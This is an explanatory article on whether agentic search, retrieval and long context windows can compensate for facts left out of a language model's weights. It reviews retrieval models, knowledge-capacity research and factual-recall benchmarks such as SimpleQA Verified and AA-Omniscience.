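# Whether agentic search and long context can make up for knowledge left out of a language model's weights

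## What the performance gap is and how to measure it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The weights come to hold facts, such as capital cities and drug interactions, as well as grammar and style. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state or use from its weights alone, without documents or tools. Developers can also offload knowledge, which means keeping it outside the weights and supplying it when the model runs. Models that depend on offloading have usually performed worse than models that carry their knowledge in their weights. Researchers disagree about whether search agents and very long inputs will close this gap, partly because they measure different things.

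### How facts get into the weights

A language model learns facts by being trained to predict words, rather than by having people enter them one by one. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the sentence "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom". The network guesses the missing word, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make "pound" more likely next time. After enough such sentences, the network produces "pound" without being given a document. The fact is now somewhere in the weights, though it is hard to say where.

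Which facts survive this process is partly luck. *LMEnt*, a 2025 project that traced facts through training, found that models keep learning and forgetting them until training ends. The models lost some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in one stretch of training, and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer.

Larger models can answer more questions from their weights alone. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) took T5, a family of Google models, and trained it further to answer questions with no other material provided. They called this closed-book question answering because the model, like a student in a closed-book exam, has to rely on what it has memorised. An open-book system can consult an outside source. The largest version of T5 had 11 billion parameters (another word for weights),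 fifty times as many as the 220-million-parameter version. Its closed-book score was 32.6 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 25.9 for the smaller version. On TriviaQA, which comes from quiz websites, the scores were 50.1 and 29.1. Closed-book tests are still in use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes one with 2,104 questions, all answerable from Wikipedia and all difficult for the open models used to filter them.

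### Retrieval, agentic search and long context

Retrieval fetches passages from an external store, such as a database or an index of documents, and places them in the model's input. In the usual design a second, smaller network converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. It converts the question in the same way, and the system picks the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. Guu and colleagues write the whole procedure as a probability:

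p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · p(z | x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and the sum runs over passages z. The first factor is how likely the model is to answer y after reading z, and the second is how relevant the retriever rates z. In practice the system sums over only a few top-rated passages, because almost all the others contribute very little.

A retriever of this kind usually runs once per question. That works for "who wrote *Middlemarch*?" but works badly for "where did the finance minister's predecessor go to university?", because a good query about the university needs the predecessor's name, which has to be found first. In agentic search, the model writes a query, reads the results and decides what to look for next. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes this as a shift from giving the model evidence to letting it use search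 as a tool, and uses the term "deep research agents" for systems that plan, search over many turns and combine what they find. *ITER* (2026) points out that each query in agentic search serves an intermediate need that arose during the search, while many retrievers were trained on stand-alone questions.

A long context window is a different remedy. The context window is the text that a model can attend to at one time, measured in tokens. If it is large enough, it can hold all the documents, with no need to select among them. For years this took too much computation. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, decided against joining their retrieved documents into one long input because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length, so ten times as many documents would take a hundred times the computation. Windows have grown a great deal since, but they are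 still much smaller than a library. English Wikipedia alone contains about 2.87 billion tokens by one count, so a window of a million tokens would hold less than a two-thousandth of it, and the system would still need a way to select which part to include.

### The offloading gap

Take two models that cost the same amount of computation to train. One is ordinary. The other is an offloaded model, whose developers kept a body of facts out of its weights and put them in an external store. Each sits the same test twice, closed-book and then open-book. The numbers here are invented:

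| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 60 | 80 |
| Offloaded model | 20 | 74 |
| Difference | 40 | 6 |

The offloading gap is the ordinary model's open-book score minus the offloaded model's open-book score, when both are trained with the same amount of compute and tested with the same tools and budget. In the example, the gap is 6.

The closed-book difference of 40 is large by design. It confirms that the facts are missing from the offloaded model's weights, but it is very little evidence of how useful that model is with its store attached. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference on a closed-book test of factual recall, where an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 34.7 and its counterpart trained to externalise facts scored 3.9.

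Comparing the offloaded model's 74 with search to the ordinary model's 60 without it makes the offloaded model look 14 points better, but shows only that a model with search beat one without it. Anyone who can attach search to one model can normally attach it to the other. With the same tools, the ordinary model gains 20 points and scores 80, which puts the offloaded model 6 points behind. The comparison of 74 with 60 therefore cannot show that knowledge in the weights has stopped mattering. It does answer the narrower question of whether a small model with search can replace a large one without it, which may matter to someone paying for the large one.

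The definition requires equal training compute because a smaller or less trained model will do worse for reasons unrelated to where its facts are stored. The test budget matters too, because a model allowed fifty searches per question has an advantage over a model allowed one. Some researchers convert the result into a compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute an unaided model would need to match the aided one. This multiplier is based on the 74-against-60 comparison, so it measures how much the tools help, not the offloading gap.

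Even a fair pair of open-book scores can mislead, depending on which text the testers supply. *NanoKnow* (2026) gave small models either a passage from their own training data that contained the answer or the passage used to write the question, and they did better with the latter. It compares the first to a textbook and the second to an answer booklet. A test that supplies the right page measures reading but leaves out search, which a model with less knowledge in its weights would depend on. A closed-book ranking is also a poor guide to an open-book one. On *ListQA* (2026), a test that asks for lists of facts, Google's Gemma 4 31B trailed GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite closed-book but overtook both once the models had the source page.

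Automatic marking also introduces error. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that the automatic marker had rejected and found that 57 were not clear mistakes. The model had phrased the answer differently, given a correct answer missing from the key, or faced a question that nobody could answer without more context. Their corrected score for T5 was 57.8, while its automatically marked scores were in the thirties or below. An error of that size would obscure a gap of 6 points. It would matter less if it affected closed-book and open-book systems equally, but Roberts and colleagues suspect that it affects open-book systems less. The result can also depend on the metric. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that retrieval helped smaller models more when they measured the probability given to the right answer, and larger models more when they counted correct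 choices.

### The early retrieval models

The idea that lookup might replace some training goes back at least to kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues introduced in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). They ran a trained model over a large text collection and stored a vector for each context together with the word that followed it. To predict a new word, the system found the most similar stored contexts and combined the words that had followed them with the model's own prediction. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better). Training on about 3 billion tokens lowered this to 15.17. Letting the first model look things up in the 3 billion tokens, without further training, lowered it to 13.73, so lookup improved predictions more than training on the same text did.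 Why lookup helped is less clear than it seemed, because kNN-LM improved predictions even when the store held only text the model had already trained on. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55 percent of that improvement without retrieval, by combining two of the network's internal representations.

The 2020 systems moved from predicting words to answering questions. REALM trained the retriever together with the model, rewarding it for finding passages that made the right answer more likely. With 330 million parameters, it scored 40.4 on Natural Questions, against 34.5 for the 11-billion-parameter T5 (Roberts and colleagues report 32.6 for T5). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) described a system that combined a retriever over 21 million Wikipedia passages with a model that writes its answers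 freely, and scored 44.5. The paper's name for the method, usually shortened to RAG, is now the common term for one-step retrieval.

Later claims for retrieval were larger. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues presented RETRO in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021). They reported that RETRO, using a database of 2 trillion tokens, matched GPT-3 on a broad collection of text with 25 times fewer parameters. They also cautioned that some of the gain came from copying where test documents overlapped with the database. Atlas, a retrieval model with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4 on Natural Questions after seeing 64 examples, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 39.6. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where finding a passage is often not enough to answer the question, Atlas scored 47.9, while DeepMind's Chinchilla,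 trained with about fourteen times as much compute, scored 67.5.

All of the victories over larger models in this history are like the comparison of 74 with 60, because the small model could look things up and the large one could not. Izacard and colleagues report one fairer comparison. Other researchers had connected Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to Google Search, and it scored 38.4 on Natural Questions. Atlas scored 38.7 with the same 15 examples and the same number of passages. Gopher without search had scored only 28.2 in a test with 64 examples, so most of Atlas's apparent lead disappears once both models can look things up. A tie is still impressive for a model that is 25 times smaller and needed far less computation per question.

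But the developers of Atlas and the other models trained them on ordinary text, facts included, and added retrieval on top, so none of them was an offloaded model in the sense defined above. With its database switched off, RETRO predicted text nearly as well as a standard model of its size, so most of the knowledge was still in its weights. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the RAG system still gave it 11.8 percent of the time. These experiments are good evidence that retrieval adds something to parametric knowledge, but they don't show what happens when a developer removes that knowledge.

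### Why keep knowledge outside the weights

The original motive for retrieval was to limit model size. Guu and colleagues observed that a network has limited room for facts, so covering more of them means training a larger network, which soon becomes prohibitively expensive. Expanding a text index costs far less.

An index is also easier to update than a model's weights. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. It named 70 percent of the 2016 leaders correctly with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders after they swapped in a 2018 copy without retraining. In a similar test, Atlas was trained on answers from 2017 and then given a 2020 index. It answered 53.1 percent of questions about 2020 correctly, compared with 2.9 percent for a closed-book T5 with the same training.

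Retrieval also allows attribution, because a reader can inspect the passages behind an answer. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that T5 lacks this, that it makes up plausible answers when its confidence is low, and that its developers have no direct way to correct or remove a particular fact. Borgeaud and colleagues suggested deleting private or offensive text from RETRO's database after training, but warned that a model with access to its whole training set can also copy private text verbatim. Deletion only works if the weights don't also hold the information, and RETRO's weights largely did. Anyone who wants to control what a model can draw on, including those who hope to keep hazardous knowledge in a restricted store, therefore has to keep that knowledge out of the weights and accept whatever performance gap results.

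Opinions differ on how much performance a model will lose if knowledge is left out of its weights. One view is that a small model that reasons and searches well can look up nearly everything it needs, so the gap will shrink until it hardly matters. The opposing view is that a model needs a great deal of knowledge in its weights to search well and understand what it finds, so models with more learned knowledge will continue to perform better. An intermediate proposal is to divide the knowledge deliberately, with a core in the weights and the rest in a separate memory.

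## The case that a small model can look up what it needs

The best-known version of this view comes from Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that training on internet text does two unrelated things to a network. It gives the network knowledge, and it develops problem-solving abilities, such as picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Karpathy wants to keep these abilities and remove much of the knowledge, leaving what he calls the "cognitive core".

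Karpathy wants to save space, but he also thinks recall gets in the way of reasoning. He suggested that models rely on what they remember and do badly when a task departs from what is on the internet. People memorise poorly, so they have to look for general patterns. A language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice, and Karpathy suspects that all this memory distracts it. He presented this as a hunch, with "maybe" and "probably", rather than as an experimental result.

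Karpathy guessed that a good core might need about a billion parameters, when the leading models had about a trillion. When asked a factual question, the core would recognise that it lacked the answer and look it up. Patel thought even a billion might be too many, given how quickly small models had been overtaking older large ones. Karpathy blames the size of current models on their training data. A random internet document is mostly junk, so he thinks most of a large model's capacity goes to memorisation. But he conceded that a model that looks up everything can't think in its head, so some basic curriculum of knowledge has to stay.

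Karpathy also argued, in a July 2024 post that the developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that models have to get larger before they can get smaller. His reason was that examples of thinking in the training text are "entangled" with facts, and it takes a capable model to rewrite the text in a cleaner form. Each generation would help to prepare the training data for the next. In the Patel interview he added that developers would probably distil the core from a much better model, which means training it to imitate that model's outputs. Distillation complicates the offloading gap, which compares models trained with equal compute, because a distilled model's ability comes partly from the compute used to train its teacher.

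### Altman's ideal model

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar ideal in 2025 in at least two wordings. The first was his answer to an audience question about customising models at AI Ascent, an event run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. According to Sequoia's official transcript, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, he said the "platonic ideal state" is "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". The context would hold a user's whole life, including every conversation, book and email, and the weights would never change. He said OpenAI could not build this yet. He was talking about personal data and did not mention tools.

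The second wording, which Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI* took from a post on X, adds tools. It describes a tiny model with "superhuman reasoning capabilities" that runs very fast and has a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool imaginable. Altman probably said this at the Snowflake Summit in San Francisco, since the article's photograph comes from that event and Snowflake's published agenda has him on stage on June 2, 2025. Excerpts from that conversation in Evans (2025), *Slow-Walking AI Hazardous to CEO Health, Warns OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, include a similar remark about models that connect to "every tool, every system", but not the line about the ideal.

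A trillion tokens is more than a hundred times the length of English Wikipedia. Karpathy's core would fetch facts when it needed them, while Altman's model would already have most of them in its context. Both men expect a model to work better from text in its context than from knowledge in its weights. Karpathy calls knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" and the context a working memory, and observes that a model answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in its context. By Patel's arithmetic, Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, has about 0.07 bits of weights for every token of its training text but uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its context, about 35 million times as much. Those figures measure storage space, not how much the model has understood.

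### The argument in four premises

Neither man set the case out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Facts use capacity. Every fact a model memorises takes up parameters that could do something else.
2. Facts go stale, and an external store is easier to update than the weights are.
3. Reasoning can be separated from facts. A model can keep its ability to solve problems after losing most of what it has memorised.
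4. Lookup keeps improving, so facts outside the weights become almost as useful as facts inside them.

If all four hold, developers should spend parameters on reasoning and leave most facts outside the model. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke explains the practical appeal. Someone who asks a model to find the most important email in an inbox doesn't need the weights that store the order of the kings of England, but the computer still multiplies through them. A model small enough to run on a phone could do this kind of job all day at almost no cost, and a short summary from search could fill in the background when an email needed it.

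### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much room facts take up in a model's weights. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Because no model could guess these values from anything else, Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. A choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a birth date drawn from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits. One person's five attributes take about 47 bits in total.

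They trained networks of many sizes on these biographies, worked out from each network's accuracy the minimum number of bits it must have stored, and divided by the number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes, provided that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. Eight bits make a byte, so:

1 billion parameters × 2 bits = 2 billion bits = 250 megabytes

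1 trillion parameters × 2 bits = 2 trillion bits = 250 gigabytes

At that rate a billion-parameter model could hold about 40 million of the invented people and nothing else.

Real training text is less favourable. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed in seven times as much junk text, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. This partly supports Karpathy's complaint about internet data. But marking the useful text with a label, much like a web domain at the top of a page, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so better-labelled data, rather than fewer facts, may be part of the remedy.

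The same estimate also gives a reason to doubt that the argument applies to the largest models. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could store. A trillion-parameter model could store more than 140 times as much. Capacity clearly limits what a billion-parameter model on a phone can know, but it may not limit the largest models at all. They may miss rare facts because those facts appear too seldom in training, in which case removing common facts would not help much.

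The strength of this reply depends on which facts the model is meant to store. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Textbooks contain much less to memorise.

A model can also store more facts without slowing down in proportion. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models, with 32 experts, lost only a factor of 1.3 in storage capacity while using 8.8 percent of their parameters at a time. Goedecke's complaint about multiplying through weights that store the kings of England therefore applies less to models of this design.

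Li's own study tests whether better training lets newer models store more facts in the same number of parameters. He wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Among 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of size. At a given size, scores rose with release date by only about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li calculates that they would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual recall had followed the "Densing Law", the finding by other researchers that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months.

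This is good evidence that storing facts uses model capacity and that training tricks have not changed that. The link with model size may be noisier than it looks, because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right.

### Why lookup outgrows memorisation

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, turned the capacity limit into a theorem. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "United Kingdom". A counting argument shows why memorising such facts takes more and more parameters. Suppose there are F facts and each could have any of V values. Then there are V^F possible databases. A network with P parameters of b bits each can take at most 2^(bP) different forms, and it needs a different form for each database it might have to memorise.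 So:

2^(bP) ≥ V^F, which means P ≥ F · log₂ V / b

Storing twice as many facts in a model's weights takes twice as many parameters. A model that can query a database only has to copy the name and the attribute from the question into a query, then copy the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues proved that a transformer, the standard type of language model, can do this at a fixed size however many people the database contains.

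Their experiments agree with the theorem. Odonnat (2026), in slides with the same title, shows the size of the smallest model that could recall 95 percent of a set of facts. This size grew in line with the number of facts for memorising models, but levelled off for models with a database. When there were few facts, the models with a database memorised them anyway and failed when given a new database. They learned the general rule for writing a query only when there were more facts. This looks like an example of Karpathy's claim that poor memory forces a learner to find patterns, although these networks had at most a few hundred thousand parameters.

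The team also trained existing models of up to 8 billion parameters on new facts. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. Teaching the models to query a database for the facts took far fewer training steps and left their scores largely intact.

The theorem assumes that every question names the person and the attribute, and that the database holds the answer and returns it correctly. It also assumes that the facts are unrelated, though real facts often depend on one another. When Houliston and colleagues made the facts depend on one another, smaller models could memorise them. The theorem doesn't cover deciding what to ask, choosing between sources that disagree or combining several findings. Odonnat lists internet access and complex agents as future extensions. Like most of the early retrieval results, the theorem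 compares a model that has a database with one that has none, so it shows that a small model is enough for this kind of recall, but not that facts in the weights have no other use.

### Stale facts and separable reasoning

The claim that facts go stale is the easiest to defend. Early retrieval systems could answer questions about a later year once their developers swapped in a newer index. Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) go further in *KARLA*, training a model to query a database mid-sentence whenever it is about to state a fact. Edits to the database take effect at once, and they report that the model follows an edited entry even when it contradicts what is stored in the model's weights.

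They also report that a model with 0.6 billion parameters beats larger ones on factual accuracy with this method. A separate model with 1.7 billion parameters helps to match names to database entries, so the full system is larger than the 0.6 billion figure suggests. Size still mattered when every model had the same database. On text about facts from YAGO, a general encyclopedic database, the 8-billion-parameter model had a lower, and therefore better, adjusted perplexity than the 0.6-billion-parameter model (5.08 versus 7.09). The adjusted score excludes the facts that the database supplies, so the larger model's advantage came from predicting the rest of the text. That advantage may reflect both better command of language and knowledge that the database lacks.

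Whether reasoning can be separated from facts is much less certain. Li's results fit the idea, because models of a given size have become better at reasoning while their recall of obscure facts has not improved, which suggests that the two use parameters differently. But those models still had plenty of facts in their weights, and only experiments that remove those facts can show what would happen without them.

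Goedecke doubts that it would go well. He points out that people learn to reason from concrete examples, and a model stripped of those examples might lose the reasoning techniques too. Reasoning itself may also need many parameters. He cites Anthropic research in which a large model had internal patterns for broad concepts such as "animal", while a small one had them only for narrower concepts such as "dog". He would like small models to succeed, partly to keep power from concentrating in a few large laboratories, but he doesn't expect the most useful models ever to be "super-reasoners with almost no general knowledge at all".

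Small search agents improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, but that helps Karpathy's case only if better search makes knowledge in the weights redundant. Goedecke notes that small models have already passed GPT-3.5, a model people once said would be transformative on a phone, and that most users still prefer large models because those improved too. Likewise, better search tools will shrink the offloading gap only if the model with less knowledge benefits more from them.

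## The case for continuing to store knowledge in weights

A model with more knowledge in its weights will probably get more out of the same search tool, because it often takes knowledge to know what to search for. Suppose a woman asks a model to plan a week of breakfasts for her father and mentions that he takes simvastatin for his cholesterol. Grapefruit can raise the level of simvastatin in the blood enough to cause harm. A model that has learned this will leave grapefruit off the menu. A model that relies on search for such facts could leave it off too, but it would have to think of checking, and nothing in a request for breakfast ideas points to a drug interaction.

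Someone on Karpathy's side could reply that the model only needs a rule, such as "check any drug the user mentions for interactions with food". That would work here. But the rule is itself knowledge, and the model would need others like it for allergies, tax deadlines, building codes and so on. A small model could easily hold a few hundred such rules, so the disagreement is partly about how many a model needs and how general they can be.

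Knowledge also helps a model judge what a search returns. In the LessWrong post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan pointed out that there are Cape Simpsons in Greenland, Alaska and the Antarctic. A model that looks up "Cape Simpson" has to notice that there are several and work out which one the user means. The pages it finds will often make this clear, so this argument is weaker than the first.

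Search can also miss connections between facts that nobody would think to look up together. One paper might report that a compound thins the blood, and another, in a different field, that people with some disease have unusually thick blood. A model that fetches the first paper has no particular reason to fetch the second, but a model trained on both might connect them.

Recall from the weights is also immediate. Unlike web search, it works on a phone with no signal, though a database stored on the phone does too.

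### Who argues for larger stores of knowledge

Li, whose test of obscure facts showed recall rising with model size, argues for part of this case. He thinks scaling still matters, even though small new models match large old ones on exams. Many exams mostly measure skills, he says, and developers keep fitting more skill into the same number of parameters. Among open models of a given size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of recalled facts, rose by only 0.03 points a month, although just ten models had published results. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so it has to store the date, and Li expects larger models to keep knowing more.

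That claim is about what extra parameters add, and it doesn't address whether a fact is more valuable in the weights than retrieved from a database. Goedecke doubts that a model's reasoning would survive if its facts were removed, which is closer to a defence of large models.

We mostly have to infer what the laboratories believe from what they build. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, credits *Kimi K2* with exceptional performance in knowledge, reasoning and coding. In its model card for the larger *Kimi K3*, it promotes video editing, chip design and research reports with interactive charts. A company might want a bigger model for any of these. Moonshot's willingness to train one is evidence that size is worth paying for, but only weak evidence that the company wants the size to store more facts.

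### Closed-book scores of large and small models

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released that year. The questions were hard enough that GPT-4o and Claude got fewer than half right. Many were similar to each other, and 119 asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates, ambiguous questions and questions that all the leading models could answer. They also corrected some wrong answers. One of the remaining questions asks which university gave David Hibbett his bachelor's degree.

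Models take the test without tools. Another language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and accepts a stated range for most numerical answers. If C is the percentage correct out of all questions and A is the percentage correct out of those attempted, the headline score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · C · A / (C + A)

A model that declines a question it would have got wrong raises A without lowering C, so the score rewards a model for knowing when it doesn't know. Haas and colleagues reported these results, in percent:

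| Model | Attempted | Correct, of all | Correct, of attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 27.8 | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.0 | 10.2 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 17.3 | 42.8 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 42.2 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 14.4 |

Google and OpenAI don't disclose the sizes of these models, but they sell Flash Lite and nano as the lightest in each family. The Gemini results are easier to interpret because all three models attempted most of the questions. Pro recalled twice as many facts as Flash and more than five times as many as Flash Lite. GPT-5 mini declined about 60 percent of the questions, so its score of 17.3 percent reflects both missing knowledge and a tendency not to answer.

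A model's reluctance to guess can badly distort these comparisons. When Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own version of the test, asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that a wrong guess carries no penalty, and the average share of declined questions fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent.

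The largest models have kept improving. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1 percent of SimpleQA Verified correctly, up from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the FACTS tests, the same upgrade cut errors by 35 percent when the model worked from memory and by 55 percent when it could search. Because recall and search improved together, it is hard to credit either one for the model's general improvement.

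These scores don't measure the offloading gap. Haas and colleagues say that models with tools get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified, so the differences between large and small models in the table should mostly disappear once both can search. This is unsurprising because most of the questions name a subject and ask for one fact about it, the kind of lookup that Houliston and colleagues' theorem covers. The test has no questions like the breakfast menu request, where nobody has said what to look up, and the best arguments for keeping knowledge in the weights are about such requests.

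A second test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), allows a comparison by known model size. Jackson, Keating and colleagues used a language model to generate its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, publishes the results. In its listing from early 2026, accuracy in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family rose with size, from 1.1 percent at 0.8 billion parameters to 12.8 percent at 4 billion, 21.0 percent at 27 billion and 31.4 percent at 397 billion. Artificial Analysis reported that by September the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 67 percent. The same model led with 68 percent on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision that dropped questions that had become too easy for the models.

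Scores depend on more than size, though. Ring-1T, with a trillion parameters, scored 19.8 percent in the early 2026 listing, slightly less than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Reasoning before answering also helps. It raised the Qwen3.5 model's score from 15.7 to 21.0 percent, above the 18.6 percent that a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family scored without reasoning. Li found a smaller average benefit, 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, and none on his most obscure questions. He suggests that reasoning helps a model find what it has stored but can't add facts that were never there.

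One result favours Karpathy's small core, which has to recognise when it lacks an answer. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate of false answers on AA-Omniscience. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to only 1 percent. A model could get the same figure by declining almost every question, so this shows that a small model can decline to answer, but not that it can tell which facts it knows.

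### Rare facts

Two 2023 studies explain much of this pattern. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question depended strongly on how many training documents mentioned the relevant person or thing. In the BLOOM family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Mallen and colleagues found that models reliably recalled facts only about popular subjects and needed retrieval for the rest.

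Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and rarity into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. An automated checker then looked up each reference to see whether it existed and whether the details were right. The formula is:

quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

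Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula accounts for 60 percent of the variation among 16 dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and for 74 to 94 percent within each of the four model families.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a network stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts overlap, and recalling one picks up interference from the others. If the directions are close to random, the typical overlap between two facts is about 1/√N, where N is the number of directions, so halving the interference takes four times as many directions. In this account, repetition in the training text strengthens a fact's signal, so a model recalls a fact when the model is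 large enough, or the fact common enough, for the signal to stand out from the interference. The data fit this explanation, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they don't rule out others.

On this view, a larger model always knows more, but each further gain takes a larger increase in size. In Li's data, ten times as many parameters added about 16 percentage points overall but only about 2 points on the most obscure questions. Models also miss many facts about famous subjects. For the best-known places and institutions in his test, they got the name right 73 percent of the time and the founding or opening year 47 percent of the time. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them include the year it opened.

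Sturgeon and Chan reran Li's analysis, flagged 9 percent of his questions as ambiguous or wrong, and found that his code scored models differently from how his paper described. (Li has since changed the scoring and removed many of the ambiguous questions.) The link between size and recall held after their corrections, and so did the finding that models of a given size have not become better at recall over time. For very rare facts, then, a developer who relies on the weights would have to make the model enormously larger to get what one successful search provides.

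### What the extra parameters are for

Developers have kept building larger open models, but most of the parameters in the new ones sit idle at any given moment. The totals below come from developers' own descriptions for the Kimi models and from the model names for the other two:

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
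| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Qwen3.5 397B A17B | 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K3, gives the same two figures for it. The research firm SemiAnalysis says Moonshot AI released the model on July 27, 2026. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 896 specialised blocks of weights. For each token, it uses 16 of these, plus 2 blocks that it always uses. It has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses only about a quarter as many at a time.

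Outsiders can't check whether the closed models have grown in the same way. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. An earlier version of his paper estimated 9.7 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan's corrections reduced that to about 1.5 trillion, but they don't consider their own figure reliable.

Parameters can store facts even when they are not in use. Allen-Zhu and Li found this with invented biographies, and results from real models are consistent with it. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in recall, while parameters in use explained 41 percent. In the Qwen3.5 family, a model with 35 billion parameters that uses only 3 billion at a time scored 20.5 percent on AA-Omniscience, almost the same as the dense 27-billion-parameter model and well above the 4-billion-parameter one.

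It is harder to rule out that developers add parameters mainly to improve skills. Smith and colleagues suggest that roughly half of a model's parameters are used for something other than facts. In the three model families they compared, recall improved by 0.22 to 0.24 for every tenfold increase in size, about half the reference rate of 0.41. But that reference rate assumes that the number of storage directions in a network grows in proportion to its number of parameters. Smith and colleagues also cite an estimate that it grows only as the 0.4 power of the number of parameters. That would lower the reference rate to about 0.16, below the rates measured in all three families. The estimate of half depends on assuming proportional growth, so it shouldn't be given much weight.

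Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, one point behind both GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). If the larger models' extra parameters were used for the skills in that index, they added very little. It seems more likely that much of the extra capacity holds facts. But this is a problem for the view that those facts make a model much more useful, because a model with a small fraction of the storage scored nearly as well.

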